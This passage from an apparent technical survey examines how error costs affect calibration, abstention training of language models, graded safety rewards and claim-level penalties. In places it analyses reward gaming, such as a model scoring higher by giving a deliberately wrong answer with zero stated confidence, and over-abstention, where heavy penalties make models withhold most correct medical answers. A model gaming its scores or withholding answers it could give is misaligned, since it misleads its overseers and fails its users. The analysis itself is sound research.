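Reweighting the training data by cost gives the right decisions but the wrong probability. That does no harm if a hospital sees only "refer" or "do not refer", but it misleads a patient who reads "50 percent". Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, partly because he expected reweighting to have little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time.

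### A figure that is safe to act on

When a question asks for a quantity, an error has a size and a direction. Suppose that overstating an elevator's capacity costs 9 points per kilogram and understating it costs 1. The economist Clive Granger analysed forecasts under lopsided costs in 1969, and the linear case has a simple solution. Raising the stated figure by a kilogram costs 9 points if the true capacity is below the figure and saves 1 if it is above. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the true capacity is below *x*. The best figure is the one at which the two effects balance:

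9*F*(*x*) = 1 − *F*(*x*), so *F*(*x*) = 0.1.

The best single number to state is therefore the 10th percentile of the model's probability distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve centred on 1,000 kilograms with a standard deviation of 50, the 10th percentile is about 936 kilograms. Stating 936 has an expected penalty of 88 points, compared with 199 for stating 1,000.

The model assigns a 90 percent probability to the true capacity being higher than 936, so 936 is a sensible answer to "How much can I safely load?" but a biased estimate of the capacity. It will mislead people who wanted an estimate. An inspector who tests the brakes with a fixed multiple of the capacity would use too light a load, and a manager who subtracts her own safety margin would be subtracting it from a figure that already has one taken off.

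The plate in the elevator also gives a cautious figure, well below the load that would break the cables, but nobody calls it a lie because people who work with rated loads know the convention. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply cannot tell that the figure includes a margin, or how large the margin is. The model could avoid the problem by giving both numbers, saying that the capacity is probably about 1,000 kilograms but that anyone who can't check the plate should stay below 930.

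When a model reports its belief as one number, the reader generally cannot use it to work out the best number for other costs. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls evenly between 0.8 and 1. If the penalty is the squared error, the best single forecast is the mean, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45). If the penalty is the absolute error, the best forecast is the median, 0.83, and neither number can be calculated from the other.

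### What reweighting does to clinical predictions

Medical risk models provide good evidence of how reweighting affects probabilities. Most illnesses are uncommon, so developers often balance the training data until it has as many patients with the illness as without it. They discard healthy patients at random, duplicate sick ones, or use a method called SMOTE to create artificial sick patients whose values lie between those of real ones. They usually do this to keep the model from ignoring the rare illness, not to express a cost, but the arithmetic is the same as when the weights do express a cost.

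van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on women with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant. They measured discrimination, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with cancer than to one without. It was 0.79 to 0.80 whether or not they balanced the data. The probabilities changed a great deal. Without balancing, they were about right on average. With it, the models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one, so this is almost exactly the exaggeration that the theory predicts.

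At the default threshold of 0.5, an ordinary model caught 31 percent of cancers, while the balanced models caught around 70 percent and raised more false alarms. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 0.19 gave much the same result and left its probabilities unchanged. The balanced models were worst for users who weighed missed cancers against false alarms differently. For a doctor who would refer patients only at a risk of 30 percent or more, following these models was worse than referring nobody.

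These were logistic regressions, which are fairly simple models. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested six algorithms, including random forests and other flexible methods, in 18 simulated situations. On average, no model trained with a correction was better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing the classes did not generally improve discrimination, and it made the Brier score worse.

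In one of their datasets, 4 percent of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Discarding healthy people left one model's discrimination at 0.83 but worsened its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Telling everyone that their risk was 4 percent would have scored about 0.038. Discrimination improved only for low blood sugar in intensive care, where discarding common cases raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, and they note that gentler ratios might do less harm.

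The distortion can be undone if the weights are known and the model has learned the reweighted data well. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, discuss a standard correction. If the developer kept a fraction *β* of the common cases and the model reports *q*, the corrected probability is

*p* = *βq*/(*βq* − *q* + 1).

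When one in nine is kept, the correction turns a reported probability of 0.5 back into 0.1. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) found that a correction of this type generally improved calibration without reducing discrimination.

Phelps and colleagues show how the formula can fail. They trained random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, to predict wildfires in part of Alberta, and then applied the formula. The predicted number of fires should not have depended on the sampling rate or on a technical setting of the trees, but the largest prediction was over 40 percent higher than the smallest. The formula greatly magnifies small differences between high probabilities, including those caused by the model's errors. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead.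 Carriero and colleagues did a simple version of this, which corrected the average predicted risk but could not make overly extreme forecasts more moderate.

A language model trained with severity weights would be harder to correct, because the weights would differ from question to question and the exaggeration might appear as a more alarming tone, which no formula could undo.

### One predictor for many users

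The case for keeping costs out of training is strongest when many people use the same model. Gopalan and colleagues mention a predictor of COVID-19 infection. The same person might be safe enough to go for a walk but not to work in a nursing home, so a model trained for one of those decisions would be wrong for the other.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes decision calibration as a condition for trusting someone else's predictions. The forecaster promises that each user in a stated group can correctly calculate her average loss from the predictions before any outcomes are known. It follows that she can do no better by adopting the decision rule of another user in the group.

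This definition shows that ordinary calibration guarantees little when there are more than two possible answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that checking whether a model's top answers are right 80 percent of the time at 80 percent confidence protects only users who choose between giving that answer and saying "I don't know". That is enough for the answer-or-abstain scheme, but not for someone who also needs to know which answers make up the other 20 percent. If a model is 80 percent sure that a dose is 5 milligrams, it matters a great deal whether the likely alternative is 4 milligrams or 50.

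Serving every possible user would require calibrating the whole list of probabilities, and the amount of data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues make the problem manageable by limiting how many actions each user chooses between. On images of skin lesions, their method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

Trustworthy predictions may still be useless. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that a predictor that always gives the average outcome satisfies even the full condition. If a tenth of callers have an emergency, a model that predicts a 10 percent chance of an emergency for every caller isn't misleading, but it can't help decide which callers need an ambulance.

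Omniprediction also requires skill. Gopalan and colleagues define an omnipredictor relative to a set of simpler models and a family of losses. Once the user chooses a loss from the family, a fixed conversion of the prediction must do almost as well, without further data, as the best simpler model trained for that loss.

Simple models cannot serve every cost ratio by themselves. In one of the paper's examples, two measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ determine the probability of an event, which is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂). A user who acts above 50 percent needs the dividing line *x*₁ = *x*₂, while one who acts above 10 percent needs *x*₁ = *x*₂/9. These lines have different slopes, so a model that can draw only one line has to be refitted for each cost ratio, and recalibrating it will not help. An omnipredictor avoids this problem by being more complex than the models it is compared with. It has to be calibrated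 within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. The guarantee covers a wide range of losses that rise steadily with the size of the error, but the construction can fail for less regular losses.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers of science have argued over the same division of labour since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work because they accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

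Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. The same hypothesis may guide many decisions, and the cost of a mistake differs between them, so no single standard of acceptance can suit them all. In his view, scientists should assign probabilities and let others combine them with their own values. The same argument supports training an AI on a proper score and applying costs later, when a decision is made.

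Rudner had foreseen that reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right for an ideal reasoner, but it is less convincing for a laboratory, where someone has to decide when to stop collecting data and publish.

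In 2000 Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument with a study of research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. She found that scientists made judgements about error well before they stated a conclusion. Pathologists looking at slides of rat livers had to decide whether to record borderline growths as tumours. Overcounting tumours would lead to needless regulation, and undercounting them would leave people exposed. A probability in a report therefore already depends on such choices.

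Douglas later argued that values may influence how much evidence a person demands before making a claim, but may not serve as evidence for it. The same distinction applies to severity weights. A higher penalty for errors about load limits raises the confidence a model needs before stating a limit. A weight that makes the model report a 10 percent risk as 50 percent uses the severity of the outcome as evidence that it is likely, which Douglas ruled out.

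### What a language model can leave to its readers

Jeffrey's proposal, like the proofs about scoring rules, suits a forecaster who gives a probability for a clearly stated event. But a chatbot's reply may contain dozens of claims, most without a stated probability. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to divide a reply into claims and give each one a calibrated confidence, so that the user can check only the doubtful ones. Few people, however, would read a page with forty of these numbers, even if they were all perfectly calibrated. In tests of six models, the method reduced calibration error on factual questions. It also exposed failures on questions built on a false premise, where users particularly need a warning.

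Such probabilities also don't cover what a reply leaves out. If it omits a drug interaction, a reader who hasn't heard of the interaction can't take it into account. The omission involves a judgement about error before any probability is given, as in the case of Douglas's pathologists.

Jeffrey also assumed that the people who receive a probability know how harmful an error would be for them. A parent who learns that a dose is 92 percent likely to be right may not know what an overdose would do, but the model often has that information. Its answer can include that the dose is probably right, that too much could damage the liver, and that the correct figure is on the package. This leaves the decision with the parent and doesn't distort the probability, but the model has to identify the possible harm before it can mention it.

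When a model acts on its own, such as by sending a payment, no reader is there to apply the costs of an error, so the model must apply them itself. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for errors rose, as it should if costs are kept out of the confidence estimate. But the models did not abstain when their confidence and the penalty implied they should.

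No model can be accurate about everything, and pretraining ignores how much harm an error could do, so a model's capacity goes largely to whatever is common in its training text. Applying costs at the decision also cannot supply knowledge a model lacks. If it knows little about paediatric doses, a high confidence threshold will only stop it from answering questions about them.

Penalty weights set by the question move training effort towards dangerous subjects and provably leave honest probabilities optimal. A developer can therefore use them in training and still apply costs at the decision. Weights set by the outcome conflict with applying costs at the decision, because they change what the probabilities mean.

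### Stating uncertainty in words

Chow's rule lets a model either answer or refuse. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that refusing withholds too much of what models know, and that models should instead answer and express their confidence in words. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one.

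Yona and colleagues base their argument on discrimination, here meaning the chance that a model has more confidence in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. Published figures for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a discrimination of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. With a discrimination of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28 percent, and the share of correct answers withheld fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more.

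The simulation applies one target to all questions. If a developer demanded a 5 percent error rate only for dangerous questions, answers about acronyms would be unaffected. But the model would withhold half of its correct answers about doses and load limits, where correct answers may matter most.

Under the proposal, a model's wording should match its internal state. It should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am not sure" when it might well give a conflicting one. Hedging every answer equally would be useless, even if the hedge matched the overall error rate. Yona and colleagues think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model needs access only to its own uncertainty, not to the truth.

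They concede that it will be hard to teach. Developers would train on fixed examples of hedged answers, but the facts a model knows change during training, so the model could learn to express doubt about things it knows. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names something obscure. They respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by arguing that a hedge can be confined to one date or one line of code.

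An error penalty of 9 sets the threshold for answering at 90 percent confidence, but "probably" could mean 70 percent or 95 percent. Where an error could injure someone, a number would be more useful, or at least a few phrases with fixed meanings.

A model can also give the same incorrect dose every time, and the proposal lets it state that dose without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can remove. A developer concerned about harm would want the model to tell the parent to check the package even when it is confident.

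## Training experiments: what happens when wrong answers cost more

Language models trained with heavier penalties for wrong answers make fewer errors, mainly because they answer fewer questions. They mostly decline questions they are likely to get wrong, but a very high penalty can make a model stop answering altogether. Nearly all the experiments apply the same penalty to every error, so there is little evidence on whether a model can learn to be more careful about drug doses than about acronyms.

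### The standard design

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task has a checkable answer, developers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The experiments change only the score for a wrong answer, subtracting *L* points as in the answer-or-abstain scheme.

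Training compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gets two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. With no penalty, the average score is 0.25, so an abstention, which scores 0, is below average and becomes less likely. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the average is −1.25, so an abstention is well above average and becomes more likely.

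GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides by the spread of the eight scores, which can cancel a severity weight. If a developer multiplies every score on a question by 9, the average and the spread both grow ninefold and the weight cancels out. Multiplying only the error penalty can fail too. If none of the eight attempts is an abstention, each is either right or wrong, and dividing by the spread gives the same result whatever the penalty is.

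### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call the standard design Reinforced Hesitation. They turned to training after finding that most models ignored a penalty stated only in the prompt. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle quotes five to seven islanders, and the model has to work out whether each one is a knight or a knave. The team trained a separate copy for each of six penalties for wrong answers: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They told every copy in the prompt that it could answer "I don't know".

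With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of new puzzles wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues report error rates below 2 percent with penalties of 1, 2 and 5. However, their detailed figures for a penalty of 1 are 77.5 percent right answers and 19.5 percent abstentions, which suggest an error rate of 3 percent. The models trained with penalties declined to answer roughly 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones.

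About a quarter of the way through training, the model with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 97 percent of the easy puzzles. By the end it abstained on only about a tenth of them, and under 1 percent of all its answers were wrong.

At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and never recovered. A better policy was available, since the model trained at a penalty of 10 would average 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20, while always abstaining scores 0. The model probably got stuck because once it abstained on every attempt, all its attempts scored 0 and training had nothing to reinforce. Starting with a low penalty and raising it gradually might avoid this, but the team kept each penalty fixed.

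Repeated asking also overcame the model's learned caution. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 the same puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent, wrong answers rose from about 3 to about 7 percent, and abstentions fell to 0.5 percent. They recommend this as a way to get more right answers with little computation. It's less attractive for dangerous questions, because a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" will eventually get an answer that the model wasn't sure enough to give at first.

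### Mathematics and medicine

The team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty *L* | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
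| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.75 | 95.8 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 points but lowered right answers by 19 points. Some of the remaining errors weren't real, because between 10 and 21 percent of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

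To see whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the unpenalised model did on the problems that the others declined. It solved 88.5 percent of all problems, but only 34 percent of those declined at a penalty of 1 and 75 percent of those declined at a penalty of 10. Declining the latter group is still correct, because answering at a penalty of 10 requires 91 percent confidence, but most of the withheld answers would have been right.

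Puzzles and competition problems mostly test reasoning, while medical questions depend more on knowledge. Caution had much greater drawbacks on the medical questions. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of short medical exam questions. They then tested it on new MedMCQA questions and on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient's case and are about ten times as long.

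| Penalty *L* | Confidence threshold (%) | MedMCQA: answered (%) | MedMCQA: accuracy when answering (%) | MedQA: answered (%) | MedQA: accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50.1 | 100 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 53.8 | 59.3 | 75.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 67 | 21.1 | 75.5 | 26.0 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 83 | 7.3 | 87.0 | 5.6 | 85.7 |

The caution carried over well to the unfamiliar format. But at a penalty of 5, the model declined 93 percent of MedMCQA questions, which cut its wrong answers from 50 percent of questions to 1 percent and its right answers from 50 percent to 6 percent. At a penalty of 10, it declined more than 99 percent. Unlike the collapse on logic puzzles, declining this often may have been close to the best the model could do, because none of the medical models was right more than 87 percent of the time when it answered, and answering at a penalty of 10 is worthwhile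 only if the model is right at least 91 percent of the time.

### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if the penalty varies by question. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem, and stated the penalty in the prompt. The model learned to abstain more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

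A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the model that was told the penalty. A model that ignores the stated penalty is, on average, trained as if the penalty were always 3.6, and the model that was told the penalty had learned to do little more than act as if this were the case.

Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, ran into the same problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and drew a new confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1 for each one. The prompt stated the threshold and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold hardly affected whether the model abstained. It declined too many problems even when errors carried no penalty, and still made errors when the threshold was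 at its highest.

These results matter for severity weights, which also require one model to apply different thresholds to different questions. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of acronym questions, with a penalty of 1, and dosage questions, with a penalty of 9. If the model learns only the average penalty of 5, it will use a confidence threshold of 83 percent for both. It will then answer too few acronym questions, where 50 percent is enough, and too many dosage questions, where it should be 90 percent sure. A model may recognize a medical question more easily than it can act on a number in its prompt, but neither team tested this.

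### Rewarding stated confidence

After the random thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues stopped telling the model the threshold. Instead, the model gives an answer along with its confidence *q*, and the score is the average of what it would have earned at every possible threshold. At each threshold *t*, they rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, which leaves the best decision unchanged. The model counts as answering at thresholds up to *q* and as abstaining above it. The average is

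right answer: *q* + ∫_*q*^1 (2*t* − 1) d*t* = 2*q* − *q*²

wrong answer: −*q* + ∫_*q*^1 (2*t* − 1) d*t* = −*q*².

This is the same as giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed that reward, adding a Brier penalty to the usual point for correctness and calling the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The two approaches agree, as Schervish's theorem implies, because the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Wu and colleagues also tried the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which gives a version of the logarithmic score.

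Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. In many of the examples, they first removed one or both paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. With ordinary training, the model was right 63.0 percent of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, because it was almost always certain. With RLCR, it was right 62.1 percent of the time and its calibration error was 0.03. On mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with RLCR.

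On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the calibration error from 0.40 in the original model to 0.46, while RLCR reduced it to 0.21. That is still a large error for someone who wants to act only on answers that are 90 percent certain.

Wu and colleagues tested their model on 100 very hard mathematics problems. Its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training, and it solved slightly more problems. The much larger GPT-5 had an error of 0.16. They then gave the model SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Its confidence was now better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it got only 6 percent right and its calibration error was 0.46, so it must have been about 50 percent confident on average. A model can therefore rank its answers in a new subject by how likely they are to be right without estimating those likelihoods accurately,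 and a severity threshold depends on accurate estimates.

### Which of these rewards are proper

The answer-or-abstain reward is proper only for reporting whether the model's confidence is above the threshold. It is still proper in this sense at each threshold when the threshold varies and appears in the prompt, but that approach failed anyway. The Brier-based reward is strictly proper for the probability that the model's answer is right.

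A proper scoring rule is not enough when the model also chooses the answer, because the model could give an answer it knows is wrong, report zero confidence, and have a perfect forecast. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward does not encourage this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model honestly reports *p*, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

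The proof fails for the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty. A model that is 50 percent sure of its best answer would expect to score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points if it gave that answer and reported its confidence honestly, but it would score 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Wu and colleagues avoid the unlimited penalty by limiting how close to 0 or 1 the confidence used in the score can be.

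Applying a severity weight to only part of the score causes the same problem. Suppose a developer multiplies only the Brier penalty by *w*, so that miscalibration loses more points on dangerous questions. A model that honestly reports its confidence *p* can then expect *p* − *wp*(1 − *p*) points, which is below zero whenever *p* is less than 1 − 1/*w*. With a weight of 9, a model that is 80 percent sure of a dose would expect −0.64 points for stating it, and would score higher by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it. Multiplying the point for correctness by 9 as well solves this. Giving "I don't know" slightly more than 0 points would at least make openly abstaining score higher than writing nonsense.

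### Training at the cost or applying it afterwards

Reinforced Hesitation trains a model with a set penalty for wrong answers, while RLCR trains it to state its confidence and lets whoever uses that confidence account for the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues compared them by training an RLCR-style model on the same MATH problems and letting it answer only when its confidence reached the right threshold for each penalty. With no penalty, the two approaches performed equally well. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models trained with the penalty scored 1.5 to 4.4 points higher per 100 problems.

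At a penalty of 10, the difference was 18.6 points. Both models got just under 3 percent of problems wrong, but the model trained for the penalty got 63 percent right, while the RLCR-style model got 43 percent right.

The gap may be partly due to the model stating its confidence in round numbers, so it may be weaker evidence for putting costs into training than it looks. Raising the RLCR threshold from 67 to 83 percent changed almost nothing, while raising it from 83 to 91 percent increased abstentions from 13 to 55 percent. About two-fifths of the answers must therefore have had a stated confidence between 83 and 91 percent. If many were at exactly 90 percent, they just missed the threshold, which was 90.9 percent before rounding. A penalty of 9, with a threshold of exactly 90 percent, might have produced a much smaller gap.

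### Penalties that depend on the kind of error

A few experiments penalize some errors more than others. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a system to assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency from their vital signs and main complaint. The system classifies patients and does not write advice, but its penalties come closest to reflecting stakes. The penalty grows with the number of levels by which the system is wrong, and is larger for under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. The team varied the ratio of the under-triage penalty to the over-triage penalty, using records of 418,100 emergency visits.

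| Cost ratio | Under-triage (%) | Over-triage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 18.5 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 led to 3.4 fewer under-triaged patients per 100 and 2.5 more over-triaged ones. Raising it from 3 to 5 led to a further 1.6 fewer under-triaged patients and 3.4 more over-triaged ones. Results from a second dataset were similar. Qiang and colleagues chose a ratio of 3 because it seemed a practical compromise, but they had not measured the harm of either error.

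The penalty is not a proper scoring rule, so the system can lower it by reporting probabilities that differ from its real estimates. The penalty multiplies each level's cost by the probability assigned to that level, and the system can minimise it by putting all its probability on one level. At a ratio of 3, that is the most urgent level for which the patient has at least a 25 percent chance of being that urgent or more so. The system also trains on a conventional loss that discourages false certainty, and its calibration error at a ratio of 3 was only 0.021. The team did not report how calibration changed as the ratio rose.

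Xu, Zhu and colleagues use "severity" differently in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They trained image-describing models on pairs of descriptions, one with errors and one corrected, and gave more weight to pairs with severe errors. A sentence's severity depends on how many kinds of error it contains and on whether the model recognises the mistake when asked. Errors about which objects are present count 20 percent more.

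Like the ERRORQUAKE scale, this measure can give the less harmful error a higher score. An invented hat that the model keeps defending scores 1.8, while a misread dose on a medicine bottle that the model admits at once scores 0.5.

The weighting helped a little. Before training, 47.3 percent of descriptions on one test mentioned an object that wasn't there. Training on unweighted pairs reduced this to 5.6 percent, and training with severity weights reduced it to 4.5 percent. Xu and colleagues didn't test giving every pair the same higher weight, so the gain may come from stronger training overall and not from weighting errors by severity.

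### OpenAI's safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a graded penalty to train GPT-5, a widely used model, to handle requests that could help someone cause harm. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse. GPT-5's reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for a reply that follows OpenAI's content policy, somewhere in between for a minor violation, and 0 for a severe one. A refusal can still earn points for helpfulness if it offers a safe alternative.

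The remaining failures became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a model judge rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of those from the older o3. These models differ in many other ways, but Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer replies from the model trained with graded penalties than from the other model.

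This is a precedent for grading violations by severity in a production model, but not for grading false statements. The safety score measures whether a reply would help someone do harm, so accurate instructions for a weapon would get the lowest score.

The formula would also have to change to discourage dangerous guesses. Its lowest reward is 0, so a severe violation can score no lower than a useless reply. Suppose a correct dose scored 1, a dangerously wrong dose 0, and advice to read the package 0.4. The model would then maximize its expected reward by stating a dose whenever it was more than 40 percent sure of it. Raising that threshold to 90 percent would require either a negative score for the wrong dose or a score of 0.9 for the advice.

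### Penalties set claim by claim

No published training experiment appears to set the penalty for each false statement based on the harm it could do. Most experiments train each model with a single penalty, and a few vary the penalty by prompt. Several recent methods weight individual claims or requirements, but not by potential harm.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long descriptions of images. A model judge compares each description with a reference, checks every difference against the image and assigns each error one of three severity levels. Severe errors include invented facts and wrong counts, and minor ones include poor wording. The researchers tried three sets of weights and counted the errors per image.

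| Weights for minor, middle and severe errors | False claims per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Even these modest weights made the model leave out more facts. At the highest setting, it made 0.86 fewer false claims per image but omitted 0.43 more facts. The formula divides the total by the largest weight, so raising that weight reduces the penalty for other errors and leaves the penalty for severe ones unchanged. This would explain the increase in omissions if the judge treats most of them as minor. The method also penalises repeated use of phrases such as "possibly", because the model could otherwise avoid errors by being vague.

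*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training penalises each false claim according to how central it is to the answer. This prevents a model from offsetting a serious error with many trivial true claims. But the most dangerous claim can be a peripheral one. For example, a reply about back pain might name the right painkiller but wrongly mention in passing that it is safe to take with alcohol.

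*MetaRubric* (2026) scores replies against a list of requirements written for each question, with weights that rise from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication". During training, weight shifts towards the requirements the model keeps failing, within limits that preserve this order. If the people writing the lists rank requirements by possible harm, the method would come close to weighting errors by the harm they could do. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses a cruder scale for a forecasting agent. If the agent fabricates a fact, its score for that stage becomes −1, while a shallow search only lowers the score.

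Weighting claims also requires deciding which claim caused a failure. Wu and colleagues trained a version of their model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although they could check only the final answer. Multiplying the confidences let the model stay overconfident about every step, because ten steps at 80 percent multiply to only 11 percent. Using the lowest confidence instead encouraged the model to find its weakest step, and the resulting confidences better separated right steps from wrong ones.

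### What a test of stakes-based penalties would need

These experiments show that a penalty in training can change when a model answers, even for a small model that is unaffected by the same penalty stated in a prompt. They can't show that weighting the penalty by potential harm reduces harm, because none measured harm and most had no dangerous questions to compare with harmless ones.

A direct test would train two models on a mix of dosage and acronym questions. The first would receive a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer about a dose and 1 for a wrong answer about an acronym. The second would receive the same penalty for both, set so that the two models answered the same share of questions overall. If the weights work, the first model should make fewer dosage errors than the second and still guess at acronyms. Testing both models on load limits or electrical wiring, topics left out of training,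 would show whether the first had learned to be careful wherever errors are dangerous or only on medical questions.

The test would also need a very reliable judge. Most of the experiments used puzzles, sums or multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. Medical advice in ordinary prose needs a model judge or an expert, and high penalties magnify the effect of their mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and an accepted claim earns 1 point while a rejected one loses 9, then a true claim earns an average of 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 points, the same as saying nothing. The judge used to evaluate *ClaimDiff-RL* assessed about 87 percent of individual claims correctly, according to a check by three experts. With a judge like that, a high enough penalty could teach a model to withhold correct dosage advice.

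## Prompt experiments: whether models act on penalties they are told

Models respond weakly to penalties stated in the prompt. If they responded strongly enough, a developer could state the penalty there instead of training a separate model for each one. The strongest models in these experiments abstain more as the stated penalty rises, but not nearly enough, and many others hardly react. A small change in wording often has more effect than a large change in the penalty.

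### Open rubrics

In most tests with an error penalty, evaluators subtract the points after the model has answered, so the model can't take the penalty into account. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule next to each question, which they call an open rubric. The evaluator then doesn't need to judge privately how harmful each error would be. The model's task is to be right as often as possible and abstain when its confidence is below the stated threshold.

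They express the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand than negative marks and which calls for the same decisions. At a threshold of 75 percent, they use the added text to instruct the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75 percent, and to explain that an abstention counts as 75 percent correct. They still report scores on the penalty scale, where an abstention earns 0.

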